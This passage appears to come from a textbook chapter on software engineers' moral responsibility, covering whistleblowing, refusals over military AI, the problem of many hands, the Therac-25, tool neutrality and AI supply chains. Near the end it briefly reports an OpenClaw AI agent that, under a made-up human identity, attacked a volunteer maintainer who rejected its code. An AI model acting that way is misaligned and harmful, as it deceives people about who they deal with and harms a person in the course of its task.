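Resigning may do little for anyone who has already lost money, even though it looks like the most serious protest because the programmer gives up so much. Suppose the programmer wrote the rule in good faith, and it has wrongly closed 1,000 claims by the time they learn the truth. Resigning quietly keeps them from contributing to the next 500 closures, provided those don't depend on code they have already delivered, but it doesn't help the first 1,000 people. Those people need somebody to tell them, an inspector or a court that the agency owes them money, and the programmer is one of the few who can. The programmer also has a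 stronger reason to disclose the harm than a colleague who only heard about it, because the programmer helped to cause it, even if innocently.

Disclosure can also hurt people. A programmer who copies the database to a journalist exposes the claimants' private details, but sending the specification and the post room's figures to the agency's inspector does not. The philosopher Richard De George proposed that engineers may go public if the harm is serious and their superiors and the organisation's own procedures have failed them. He thought they *must* do so only if they also have convincing evidence and good reason to expect that it will work. His requirement for evidence is sensible, but requiring engineers to try everyone inside first is too strict if the person at the top designed the harm and would use the time to hide it.

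### Refusals over military AI

Programmers who refuse together are harder to replace. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

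The Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir, and Maven continued, so premise 2 turned out to be roughly true if the employees' goal was to stop the project. If they wanted to change what Google did, they succeeded for several years, until the company dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

In 2026 the dispute was between the Pentagon and a supplier, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic did a lot of military work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described using AI to defend democracies as existentially important and said Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). But Anthropic's contracts prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

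Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. In March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

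Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what was at stake. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might be mainly about what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". Anthropic told the magazine that the compromise wording came with legal language that would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards at will.

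A replacement appeared on the night of the deadline, when OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to hold to the limits Anthropic had set. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that another would give in. The letter was an attempt to make premise 2 false, since a company cannot claim that a rival would do the work if its rivals also refuse. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation.

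Anthropic challenged its designation in two courts, with opposite results. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, issued under a different law. It found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Writing on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

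Neither court was deciding whether Anthropic was morally right to refuse. Whether a government can lawfully punish a refusal doesn't settle whether the refusal was right.

### Serving an elected government

Engineers have serious reasons to build for a democracy's armed forces. Florman's worry about unelected experts applies to these engineers and their employers. Legislators set the armed forces' budget, and courts can review some of what the forces do, but if every supplier decides which lawful operations to support, defence policy comes to depend on a few companies' opinions. Amodei accepts part of this argument, and DW quotes his statement that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

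Commanders also need to know that their equipment will work. The majority in Washington took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Soldiers could die because someone at the supplier had a different idea of what counts as surveillance. Officers may also have secret information that changes how they see an operation, and they can't share it with every supplier.

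The work can save lives too. Software that recognises vehicles in drone footage might help a commander notice that a target is a bus. If every engineer who worries about killing civilians leaves the project, only engineers who don't will be left to build it. A country whose best engineers all refuse military work may also be unable to defend itself against one whose engineers aren't free to refuse.

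People who refuse can accept all of this and still defend their refusal. An election gives officials the authority to decide what the state does and buys, but it doesn't entitle them to any particular person's work, except perhaps under conscription. When a supplier declines a contract, the government can still hire another, as the Pentagon did both times.

"Any lawful use" also covers more than it seems. American agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine these into detailed accounts of millions of lives before any legislature had considered whether to allow this. Surveillance on that scale could frighten journalists and opposition parties, and so damage the elections that give the government its authority. Respect for democracy can therefore be a reason to refuse.

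The people who build autonomous weapons know things about their reliability that voters and generals may not. Defense News reports Anthropic's view that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in such weapons. Whether a country should want them is a political question, but even Florman would want to hear from engineers about whether the weapons can distinguish a soldier from a farmer, since that is partly an engineering question.

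The government's case is strongest against a supplier that hides restrictions or could switch off a system while soldiers are relying on it. It is much weaker against a supplier that states its limits openly before anyone depends on the product. The case gets stronger when only three or four companies can supply what the government needs, because a refusal by all of them would amount to a veto.

A single engineer whom the Pentagon can replace in a week does not overrule the voters by resigning, so an employer can't fairly tell that engineer both that refusing is pointless and that it would usurp the government's authority. Hundreds of engineers who refuse together come closer to having the veto Florman feared, and they owe the public a better explanation than one engineer does.

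## Responsibility divided among many people

In a real agency, dozens of people would probably help create and carry out the ten-day rule. The budget office sets a savings target, an analyst suggests shorter deadlines, a committee picks one, and a lawyer checks the wording. Three programmers write the code, a tester runs it, and a clerk posts the letters. When a claimant asks who stopped the rent money, each of them can truthfully name somebody else.

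The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Writing about governments, he thought the two usual responses, blaming people by rank and blaming the group as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility.

### Blaming the person at the top, or everyone

Blaming by rank holds the most senior person responsible for whatever the organisation does. This gives leaders a reason to supervise, but they can't control everything their subordinates do. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for anyone else responsible. When Volkswagen's emissions fraud came out, its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned, accepting responsibility but denying wrongdoing,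 as Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* reported. If the head of the benefits agency did the same, the analyst who suggested ten days because the forms take twelve would still work there and could suggest something similar next year.

Davis thinks more highly of the gesture. He cites President Truman's "The buck stops here" to show that people can take responsibility without knowing how they contributed to a decision. The two views are compatible if the leader who takes responsibility also tries to find out what happened.

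Blaming the whole group has a different fault. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused. A lawyer who objected to the deadline in writing would then be in the same position as the analyst who proposed it. Thompson accepts that organisations should pay fines and compensation, but he objects to stopping there because individuals will bear many of the consequences anyway and have to carry out any reform.

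His alternative is to apply the ordinary conditions for blame to each person, but more carefully. Describing the outcome precisely helps. Somebody skipped a particular safety check, even though nobody may be "the cause" of the huge oil spill that followed. Investigators at the agency should likewise ask who started the clock before the letters went out, rather than who impoverished 3,000 people.

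Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. Executives can be responsible even if they did not foresee which employee would cut corners, as long as they should have known that someone probably would. For example, an agency head who pays managers a bonus for every closed claim should expect them to close some valid ones.

### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing and described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she co-wrote with Cooper, Laufer and others, restates them using Feinberg's view that people are to blame for harm they cause by acting faultily.

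When many people build a system, it is hard to tell who caused any harm it does. Several teams write parts of a program, often on top of software from other companies, and a failure may come from the hardware or from the way two systems interact.

Developers describe bugs as a natural hazard of programming, which makes it hard to see who was at fault. This excuse gets weaker as tools improve, because leaving in an error that a standard tool would have caught starts to look negligent.

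People also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet played a part but intended nothing. The last barrier is ownership without liability, where software companies keep their rights in a product but use the licence to disclaim responsibility for what it does.

Not all of these barriers protect people who build a system for a bad end. The programmers can't call the closures a bug, because the software is supposed to close claims after ten days. Using the computer as a scapegoat protects them much better. A clerk who tells a claimant that "the system closed your claim" may be sincere, and the claimant never hears about the committee. Licence terms may settle whether the agency can recover its losses from a software supplier, but they are a poor answer to a claimant's moral complaint, because claimants never agreed to them.

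### The Therac-25

Nissenbaum's best-known example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients. Earlier machines had interlocks, physical safety devices that could stop the beam if something was wrong. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of them and relied more on software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found that one person wrote that software over several years, building on code from an older model. The Therac-20 had related software problems, but they injured nobody because it kept its interlocks.

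AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no reason for the figure.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and corrected it. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's documentation barely explained. It also displayed a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken, so she didn't know the patient was in pain and trying to get up.

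The patient was prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an AECL engineer reportedly said after the accident that the machine could not overdose a patient, although the company already knew of suspected overdoses.

Leveson and Turner warn that it is usually a serious mistake to attribute an accident to a single cause. But people can still be at fault without being the only cause. The people who left software out of the safety analysis and those who told hospitals that an overdose was impossible are responsible for different failures.

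The Therac-25 is a less useful guide to responsibility for ends, because its overdoses were malfunctions that nobody wanted. In the benefits agency, anyone who reads the specification can see that the software will close late claims. The tester has a test that the software passes if it closes a claim on the eleventh day. Unless the official has hidden how slow the post is, dividing the work among more people mostly increases the number who know what the system will do to claimants.

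### When nobody knows who did what

"Many hands" can refer to three easily confused problems. In the simplest, somebody did wrong but outsiders can't tell who. Davis points out that this is mainly a problem for people trying to blame others, since committee members know how they voted.

Better records can make it possible to identify who was responsible, though organisations don't always want them. Lawyers in one Therac-25 case could not get information about the programmer from AECL, the manufacturer, even though a single person had written the code. The 9/11 Commission deliberately avoided assigning individual blame. Thompson complains that the commission wrote "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it, which makes it hard to know whose job to redesign.

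Records can also mislead investigators about who matters most. Software teams normally use a version-control system, which records who changed each line and when. It might show which programmer added the ten-day check, while nobody took minutes at the meeting where the official explained why the deadline should be ten days. An investigator who starts from the code will find the programmer first and may never identify the official.

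### When nobody is at fault

Sometimes we could not find anyone to blame even with a complete record. Suppose no official is scheming, and the policy staff set the deadline at ten days because a survey shows forms come back eight days after posting. The programmer starts the clock when the software creates the letter, because the agency's manual says letters go out the same day. Then the post room, told to save money, starts posting only twice a week, so some letters wait three days. Those forms come back on day eleven, and the software closes the claims.

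Braham and van Hees call a situation like this a responsibility void, where people's actions together produce an outcome that none of them is responsible for. They distinguish it from fragmented responsibility, where people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The Therac-25 case looks much more like fragmented responsibility, which makes investigations harder but doesn't excuse anyone.

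True responsibility voids are probably rarer than they seem. Post rooms often change their schedules, and a competent manager would expect such a change to upset a deadline somewhere. If nobody had the job of checking, whoever organised the agency may be at fault for that. But Thompson points out that looking for an organisation's designers often leads back to the same problem, since its structure may have resulted from many decisions over many years.

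Thompson therefore suggests looking forward and appointing overseers to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. As he says, this solution to the problem of many hands requires more people. The benefits agency could make one person responsible for comparing closures and successful appeals every month. If that person ignores a sudden rise, they can be blamed for the next 500 wrongful closures, even if everyone else has behaved reasonably.

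Overseers must be independent and know the organisation well, but these requirements conflict. Someone who has worked in the post room for twenty years will hear about the new schedule over lunch, but may not want to report a friend. Independence seems more important if the harm is intended. An overseer who depends on the official for promotion is unlikely to object to closures the official wants.

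### When the group answers for more than its members

Thompson thinks some blame can be left over even after everyone has received their fair share. Thirty people may each make a small mistake that contributes to a disaster much worse than anything they did individually. In their 2015 book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (reviewed in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*), the philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem of many hands as the extreme case, in which it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not to hold any individual responsible for it.

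The agency with the slow post room could fit this definition. Its staff knew about the deadline, the clock and the posting schedule, but no one person knew all three. It is reasonable to expect an agency to put such facts together, even if it would be unreasonable to expect that of the programmer or the clerk. The agency should apologise, repay the claimants and change its procedures.

The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a purer case, in which a group's voting procedure produces a decision that every member opposes. Suppose a committee votes separately on whether the forms arrive in time, whether the letter is clear and whether the appeals process corrects mistakes, and will adopt the ten-day deadline only if the answer to all three is yes.

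| | Forms arrive in time | Letter is clear | Appeals correct mistakes | Deadline acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Suppose a committee of three votes separately on each condition for adopting a deadline. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the committee adopts the deadline, even though all three members think it should reject it. They all voted honestly, and none made the decision alone. *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* quotes Pettit, who wants to hold the group itself responsible because otherwise "the door will open to abuses".

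But the members will still be in the room when someone counts the votes. If Ana says she thinks the deadline is a mistake, the others will agree with her, and they can vote again. If they all keep quiet, each is to blame for that. Pettit's case is more convincing in a large organisation, where people answer separate questions by email and don't see the result until it is in the software.

Van de Poel and colleagues want to prevent such gaps by having the people concerned help decide who is responsible for what. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that people with different moral theories would agree on what is fair. This seems a bigger problem for climate change, one of the book's examples, than for an office, where the programmer and the post-room manager can agree on who checks the posting dates without sharing a moral theory.

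### Whether sharing blame reduces it

Davis argues that an agency's responsibility does not reduce that of its programmers. He says blame is "not like weight", which gets lighter for each person when more people carry it. Money does work that way. If a claimant is owed $900 and an official pays $600, the programmer can owe at most $300. But the official's apology and explanation don't cover what the programmer did.

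If blame were a fixed amount shared among wrongdoers, each could reduce their share by recruiting others. An official with one programmer would bear half the blame, and an official with nine would bear a tenth, even though the claimants would lose just as much and more people would have done wrong. Davis's reply therefore succeeds against people who each knew what the rule would do and helped anyway.

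Davis's reply doesn't make everyone equally blameworthy. The tester who ran one check is less to blame than the analyst who invented the deadline, but only because the tester did less. Hiring forty more testers would not make the analyst any less to blame. The reply also gives no grounds for blaming anyone when no individual was at fault.

Working in a large group can still affect blame by changing what a person can reasonably believe. A programmer who knows that the agency's lawyers review every deadline has some reason to think a particular deadline is lawful. Someone who merely assumes that one of forty colleagues has checked has a much worse excuse, particularly if all forty are assuming the same thing.

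### Experiments on delegating and being pivotal

Laboratory evidence suggests that, rightly or wrongly, people blame the person who makes the final choice in a shared decision. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put participants in groups of four. One of them, the dictator, could divide 20 points equally, five each, or unequally, with nine each for the dictator and a second player and one each for the two receivers. The dictator could also let the second player choose. In the main version, a receiver could then give up one point to take up to seven points away from the others.

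Receivers mostly punished whoever chose the unequal split, whether that was the dictator or a second player to whom the dictator had delegated the choice. Dictators seem to have expected this, since 55 percent delegated when receivers could punish and only 17 percent did when receivers couldn't.

Punishment in a laboratory shows whom people blame, and they can blame the wrong person. In this experiment, the receivers were too lenient with dictators who delegated. Those dictators had good reason to expect the unequal split, because the second player also stood to gain four points from it.

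The second player had a real choice, unlike a programmer with a complete specification. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to write a vague specification. If the official asks only for lower spending, the programmer who thinks of the ten-day rule is its author, and the public may forget that the official asked for the cut.

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech studied how people behave when their own choice may not settle the outcome. A person is *pivotal* if the outcome depends on their choice. Participants deciding alone could take ten euros and have a mouse killed, or refuse the money and save it. The mice were healthy surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the study. In another condition, eight people decided at the same time, and all eight mice died if even one person agreed to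 the killing.

About 46 percent of the people deciding alone agreed to the killing of mice, compared with nearly 60 percent of those in groups. Participants' beliefs about whether their own choice would decide the outcome explained much of the difference. A second experiment, which used a charitable donation instead of mice, produced a similar effect.

The group rule would have been deadly even if it had not changed anyone's behaviour. If each of eight people independently has a 46 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all eight refuse is 0.54⁸, or about 0.7 percent, so even a group in which most people would rather save the mice will almost always kill them.

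Organisations that separate deciding from building can create either kind of situation. If the official can offer the ten-day rule to eight programmers until one accepts, each programmer is in roughly the same position as someone in the mouse groups. If the software can't go live until a named programmer, tester and lawyer have all approved it, any one of them can stop it, so none can say that refusing would change nothing.

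Giving each of them a permanent veto would raise Florman's worry about unelected engineers again. The agency could instead let any objection halt the release until someone outside the project, such as the agency's inspector, has answered it in writing. It could also require the official to sign each rule that affects payments and state the reason for it, which would make it harder to shift blame to the programmers. Both measures would also delay good changes, such as extending a deadline that turned out to be too short.

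## Machine-learning systems put to many uses by others

Everyone at the benefits agency worked on software with one end, but engineers who build machine-learning models often have no single end in view. These models are programs that get most of their behaviour from training data instead of hand-written rules. A large language model can draft a complaint to a landlord, a school play, or a letter that tricks a pensioner out of her savings. These are usually *downstream uses*, meaning uses by people who receive a system after its builders have finished their part.

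Since no commissioner chose the fraud, the builders can't blame one, but they can say that they made a neutral tool and that only its users are responsible for what they do with it.

### Whether tools are neutral

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this view in a 2014 paper titled after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Boaz Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. If tools contained values in any interesting sense, people could find them by examining the tools. People can't, so tools contain either no values or values only in the trivial sense that every human decision reflects somebody's values.

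Robert Moses supposedly kept buses off the New York parkways by building the overpasses low. Pitt asks readers to imagine the blueprint of one of these overpasses. It gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on it marks one number as a human value and the other as plain engineering. Historians dispute the story about Moses, but Pitt's point doesn't depend on it. Pitt also thinks that talk of values in technology helps people escape responsibility. People choose to use a machine, he writes, and "can't blame the machine" for what they do with it.

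Miller answers that values in a design often work best when nobody notices them. A bench with high bars between the seats stops homeless people from sleeping on it. Most passers-by see only a bench, but anyone who asks what the bars are for can work it out. By Miller's test, a tool embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain features to perform that function well, and nothing else would reasonably justify those features. The furnaces in the Nazi death camps meet this test because they had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep one person's ashes apart from another's.

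Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, also rejects Pitt's view, but thinks Miller does so for the wrong reasons. Heyndels argues that Pitt mistakenly describes a bridge as bricks and measurements when it is also something people made for a purpose, which historians can investigate. Heyndels adds that the values in a tool can change if most people start using it for something its designer never intended.

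Engineers who train a model to pick out members of one religious minority on street cameras have to label thousands of faces by religion. It is hard to think of a decent reason for doing that, so the model is not neutral by Miller's test. But a general language model uses the same skills to write a fraudulent letter as to write a complaint to a landlord, and there are plenty of good reasons to give it those skills. Its builders can therefore accept everything Miller says and still call it neutral about fraud, at least until fraud becomes most of what people use it for.

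A tool's neutrality doesn't clear its builders, because the dispute is about what people did, including making the tool and handing it over. Lending a crowbar to a known burglar is complicity, though the crowbar itself is neutral. Even if Pitt is right that a machine can't be blamed, the people who built, sold and used it still can be.

Miller considers the reply that engineers should refuse to build neutral tools if they expect people to misuse them. He thinks expected misuse is a weaker reason to refuse than evil in the design itself, since engineers must then weigh the bad uses against the good ones. That weighing seems unavoidable for a general-purpose model.

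### Weapons and what they are for

Weapons designers have a weaker claim to neutrality. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, the philosopher John Forge discusses Mikhail Kalashnikov, who invented the AK-47 rifle. Kalashnikov said in 2006 that he was upset when he saw his guns kill peaceful people, and that he calmed down by telling himself he had invented the rifle to protect his country. Forge applies what he calls the means principle, which forbids knowingly giving others the means to do unjustified harm. Designers can break this principle without hurting anyone in the laboratory, because weapons exist to kill and destroy.

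Galliott and Forge (2021), in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, disagree about how far designers' responsibility extends. Forge holds that designers are always responsible for an object's *primary* purpose. The primary purpose of an assault rifle is to kill or injure, because its designer made it to do that. Frightening off an attacker is a *derivative* purpose, since it works only because the rifle can kill. Holding a flower in the barrel is a *secondary* purpose, which has nothing to do with killing.

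Forge does not hold weapons designers responsible for every death their weapons cause. Paul Mauser designed a rifle in 1898 that German death squads used in the Soviet Union more than forty years later, and Forge doesn't hold him responsible for those massacres. Forge holds a designer responsible for particular killings only if she had reason to believe that people would use her weapon in that conflict.

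Even so, Forge concludes that a moral person won't design weapons at all, because designs outlive the reasons for them. The physicist Leo Szilard pushed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one, but the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan after Germany had surrendered. Forge thinks the Soviet Union was clearly justified in using T-34 tanks against the German invasion, but tanks of the same design helped crush uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956.

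This conclusion is stricter than Forge's principle, which allows people to provide the means to harm if they have good reason to believe that doing so will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. A Soviet tank designer in 1941 could have met this condition without knowing that every later use of the tank would be just. In writing about Kalashnikov, Forge also allowed weapons research under an immediate threat of aggression.

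Galliott, who has worked for military forces, agrees that designers answer for uses they intend or could reasonably foresee. But he thinks they should stay and build in safeguards, such as making a missile abort its strike if it detects the Red Cross symbol. He objects that Forge's reasoning would also rule out designing new cars, since cars kill people. Forge replies that if a terrorist kills people with a truck, nobody holds the truck's designer responsible, because killing is only a secondary purpose of a truck.

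The reply works for trucks but less well for language models. Someone who puts a flower in a rifle barrel makes no use of the rifle's power to kill, but someone who has a model write a fraudulent letter relies on its ability to write whatever people ask for. In Forge's terms, fraud looks more like a derivative purpose of the model than a secondary one. He says only that designers are *always* responsible for primary purposes, so whether they are responsible for fraud would depend on the word "knowingly" in the means principle. An engineer who trains a model to choose targets for an autonomous weapon can't appeal to the truck example, since the purpose of that system is to cause harm.

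### When a later choice breaks the chain

When a fraudster uses a language model to rob a pensioner, the fraudster's free choice comes between the model's builder and the harm. Lawyers often treat a later person's free, deliberate and informed act as breaking the chain of causation, so courts do not trace the harm back any further. The principle has moral appeal too. If a hardware shop sells a hammer to a stranger who murders someone with it a month later, few people would blame the shopkeeper.

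But the murderer's free choice can't fully excuse the seller. Selling the same hammer to a man who is shouting that he will kill his brother is wrong, even though that man chooses just as freely, because the seller could expect and prevent more. According to Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, legal responsibility for a human agent's actions or a machine's failure similarly depends on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took.

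Some later choices by others relieve the builders of most of the responsibility. Suppose a fraudster gets hold of a model, spends three weeks retraining it on stolen letters, and removes the filter its builders put in. The builders may have to explain why this was possible, but the fraudster did most of the work behind the fraud. Builders also have an excuse if a customer deceived them by convincingly claiming to run a charity.

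Builders still bear responsibility for misuse when they could foresee it, the tool works for the wrongdoer as delivered, and a simple precaution would have prevented it. A company that sells voice-cloning software can expect some customers to defraud elderly people by imitating their grandchildren over the phone. If the software doesn't require proof that the person whose voice is cloned has consented, the company can't claim to be surprised by the first such fraud.

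A use must be more than imaginable to count as foreseeable. Anyone can imagine a poisoner who keeps notes in a spreadsheet, but nobody should blame the programmers who wrote the spreadsheet software, because it adds almost nothing to the poisoning. A model that writes ten thousand personal letters in an hour, however, adds a great deal to a fraud.

### What each party knows and controls

A model usually passes through several organisations before it helps or harms anyone. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One company trains the *base model*, a large language model, on general text. The company behind the app then *fine-tunes* it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, in this case supplied by two hospitals. Doctors use the finished app on patients who may never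 have heard of either company.

Reed and colleagues observe that nobody in such a chain has complete information. Developers know their model's limits but not how people will use it. The companies that adapt the model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they work closest to where harm occurs. Users know what they want the system for but may not know about faults found earlier in the chain. The table extends this to the medical app.

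| Party | Usually knows | Usually controls | Often doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital supplying data | Where the records came from | Whether to share them, and on what terms | Everything the model learns from them |
| Base-model developer | The model's limits and common failures | Training, general safeguards and access | Particular uses |
| Engineer adapting the model | The customer and the task | Fine-tuning examples and instructions | How the developer trained the base model |
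| Company selling the app | Complaints and patterns of use | Design, monitoring and choice of customers | Faults that came with the model |
| Doctor using the app | The purpose of each request | Whether to rely on the summary | Hidden instructions and known failures |
| Patient | What happened to them | Very little | Who built what |

One company may appear in several of these rows. If it both trains the model and sells the app, its staff can hardly complain that another organisation withheld information from them.

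Hopkins and colleagues compare modular components to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined, and AI components to a blended soup. If the medical app leaves out patients' allergies, its engineers may be unable to tell from the finished model whether the general text, the hospital records or the fine-tuning caused the problem. They may also be unable to reverse a choice the base-model developer made. These limits give them a partial excuse for faults they couldn't find or fix, and give the developer a stronger reason to look for those faults before anyone builds on the model.

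Companies also guide a model's behaviour with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that takes priority over what the user asks. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, explain that the developer can write one layer and the company selling a product can add another, while users normally see neither. They tested six commercial models with descriptions of 50 demographic groups. The models described the groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. A company that mentions its customers' religion in a hidden instruction could therefore change the answers they get, even if no one in the chain decided to treat them differently.

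### Modular work and narrow responsibility

Software teams like modular work, in which each team builds a self-contained part and can ignore the details of the others. Working this way can also narrow what developers feel responsible for. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. They revised the paper in 2023, but they held the interviews before ChatGPT was released, so the answers reflect attitudes from before general-purpose chatbots became a mass product.

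The participants readily admitted that AI could do harm, but usually thought somebody else in the chain should deal with it. One compared the work to making equipment that makes pipe, which a customer uses to make gun barrels, and saw no way to stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation didn't consider it his job to deal with bias, because he thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence customers was glad that programme managers dealt with the users, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

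Widder and Nafus report that the translation engineer seemed to be stating facts, not making excuses. Participants believed they had more control when a system had fewer possible uses, and they were partly right. The defence contractor, for example, could vet its customers.

The pipe-equipment comparison is weaker than the speaker thought. A maker of such equipment can't control each barrel, but can decide whom to sell to and can find out whether one customer in ten is supplying a militia. The technical lead's ignorance also looks partly chosen. If he avoids customer meetings for fear of hearing something he would object to, he is like the benefits programmer who asks not to see the post room's figures.

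Interviews with 27 people can't show how common these attitudes were, though other researchers have found similar ones. *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's literature review, lists perceived neutrality and modularity among four common barriers to responsible work. In *Thinking Upstream*, Widder and Wong (2023) call the result "ethical debt". Developers early in the chain thought their work was too general to need ethical scrutiny, and later ones felt unable to repair the flaws they inherited.

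Widder and Wong compare this to Nike, which at first denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. They suggest that AI customers ask their suppliers, for instance, whether people consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it got a fair wage. An engineer can ask such questions without understanding the whole supply chain.

The chain has grown much larger since those interviews. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 model developers and used automated searches to collect more than 13,000 public documents, dating from November 2022 to October 2026. The documents describe relationships among about 9,700 organisations, including suppliers of models, data, chips and money. The map leaves out private deals, so the full network is presumably larger. No engineer could investigate it all, but someone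 adapting a model for a hospital can ask the developer about known faults and the hospital about its plans for the model.

Nguyen and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, unless the arrangement changes. They discuss OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that uses a language model to carry out tasks largely on its own. After a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, the agent attacked the volunteer. It had a made-up human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. That person could still be responsible, even though nobody could demand an explanation from them. The case gives engineers a reason to build agents that identify their operators, since otherwise victims can only question the builders.

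Victims also need different things from different parties. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) argue that people's position and power in the chain may affect which of the four remedies in the title they can get. If the medical app omits a patient's allergy from a summary, the doctor can correct the record, but perhaps only the base-model developer can prevent the same error in later summaries.

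Reed and colleagues propose that regulators allocate responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while the regulated firm that uses the system remains primarily responsible. This also makes moral sense, because the base-model developer and the doctor then answer for different things, and neither can escape responsibility by pointing out that the other knew something they didn't.

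### One million requests a day

Suppose an engineer builds a component that helps a language model imitate a person's writing style. It handles one million requests a day. The company's audits show that 0.1 percent of these, or 1,000 a day, serve a serious wrong such as fraud. A filter would stop 60 percent of those, leaving 400. The engineer knows the rate but can't identify any of the users responsible.

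Not knowing who the users are doesn't fully excuse the engineer. A brewer who learns that one bottle in a thousand contains poison can't justify selling the beer by saying that nobody knows which bottle it is. The engineer can't turn away the individual users who would do harm, but can still decide whether to build the component and whether to include the filter.

The accounts of responsibility that apply to the benefits programmer give different answers here.

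| View | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The engineer contributes to as many as 1,000 wrongs a day | The engineer contributes to as many as 400 and has to justify doing so |
| Shared purpose | The engineer is not complicit, having no common project with the wrongdoers | The engineer is not complicit |
| Professional duty | The engineer fails to take due care if the filter is affordable | The engineer takes due care, but has to keep checking what gets through |

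On Gardner's causal account, the engineer contributes to a fraud if the fraudster uses the component's output, even if a rival service would have worked as well. The filter makes less difference if people can switch to a rival. If, for example, two thirds of the wrongdoers it stops do so, it prevents 200 wrongs a day instead of 600, which is still 73,000 a year.

On Kutz's shared-purpose account, people are complicit only if they intend to do their part in a common project. The engineer and the fraudsters have no common project, much as Twitter had none with Islamic State in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, so leaving out the filter does not make the engineer complicit. The account seems incomplete, because an engineer who could prevent hundreds of frauds a day with a week's work, and doesn't bother, has done something wrong even without wishing anyone ill.

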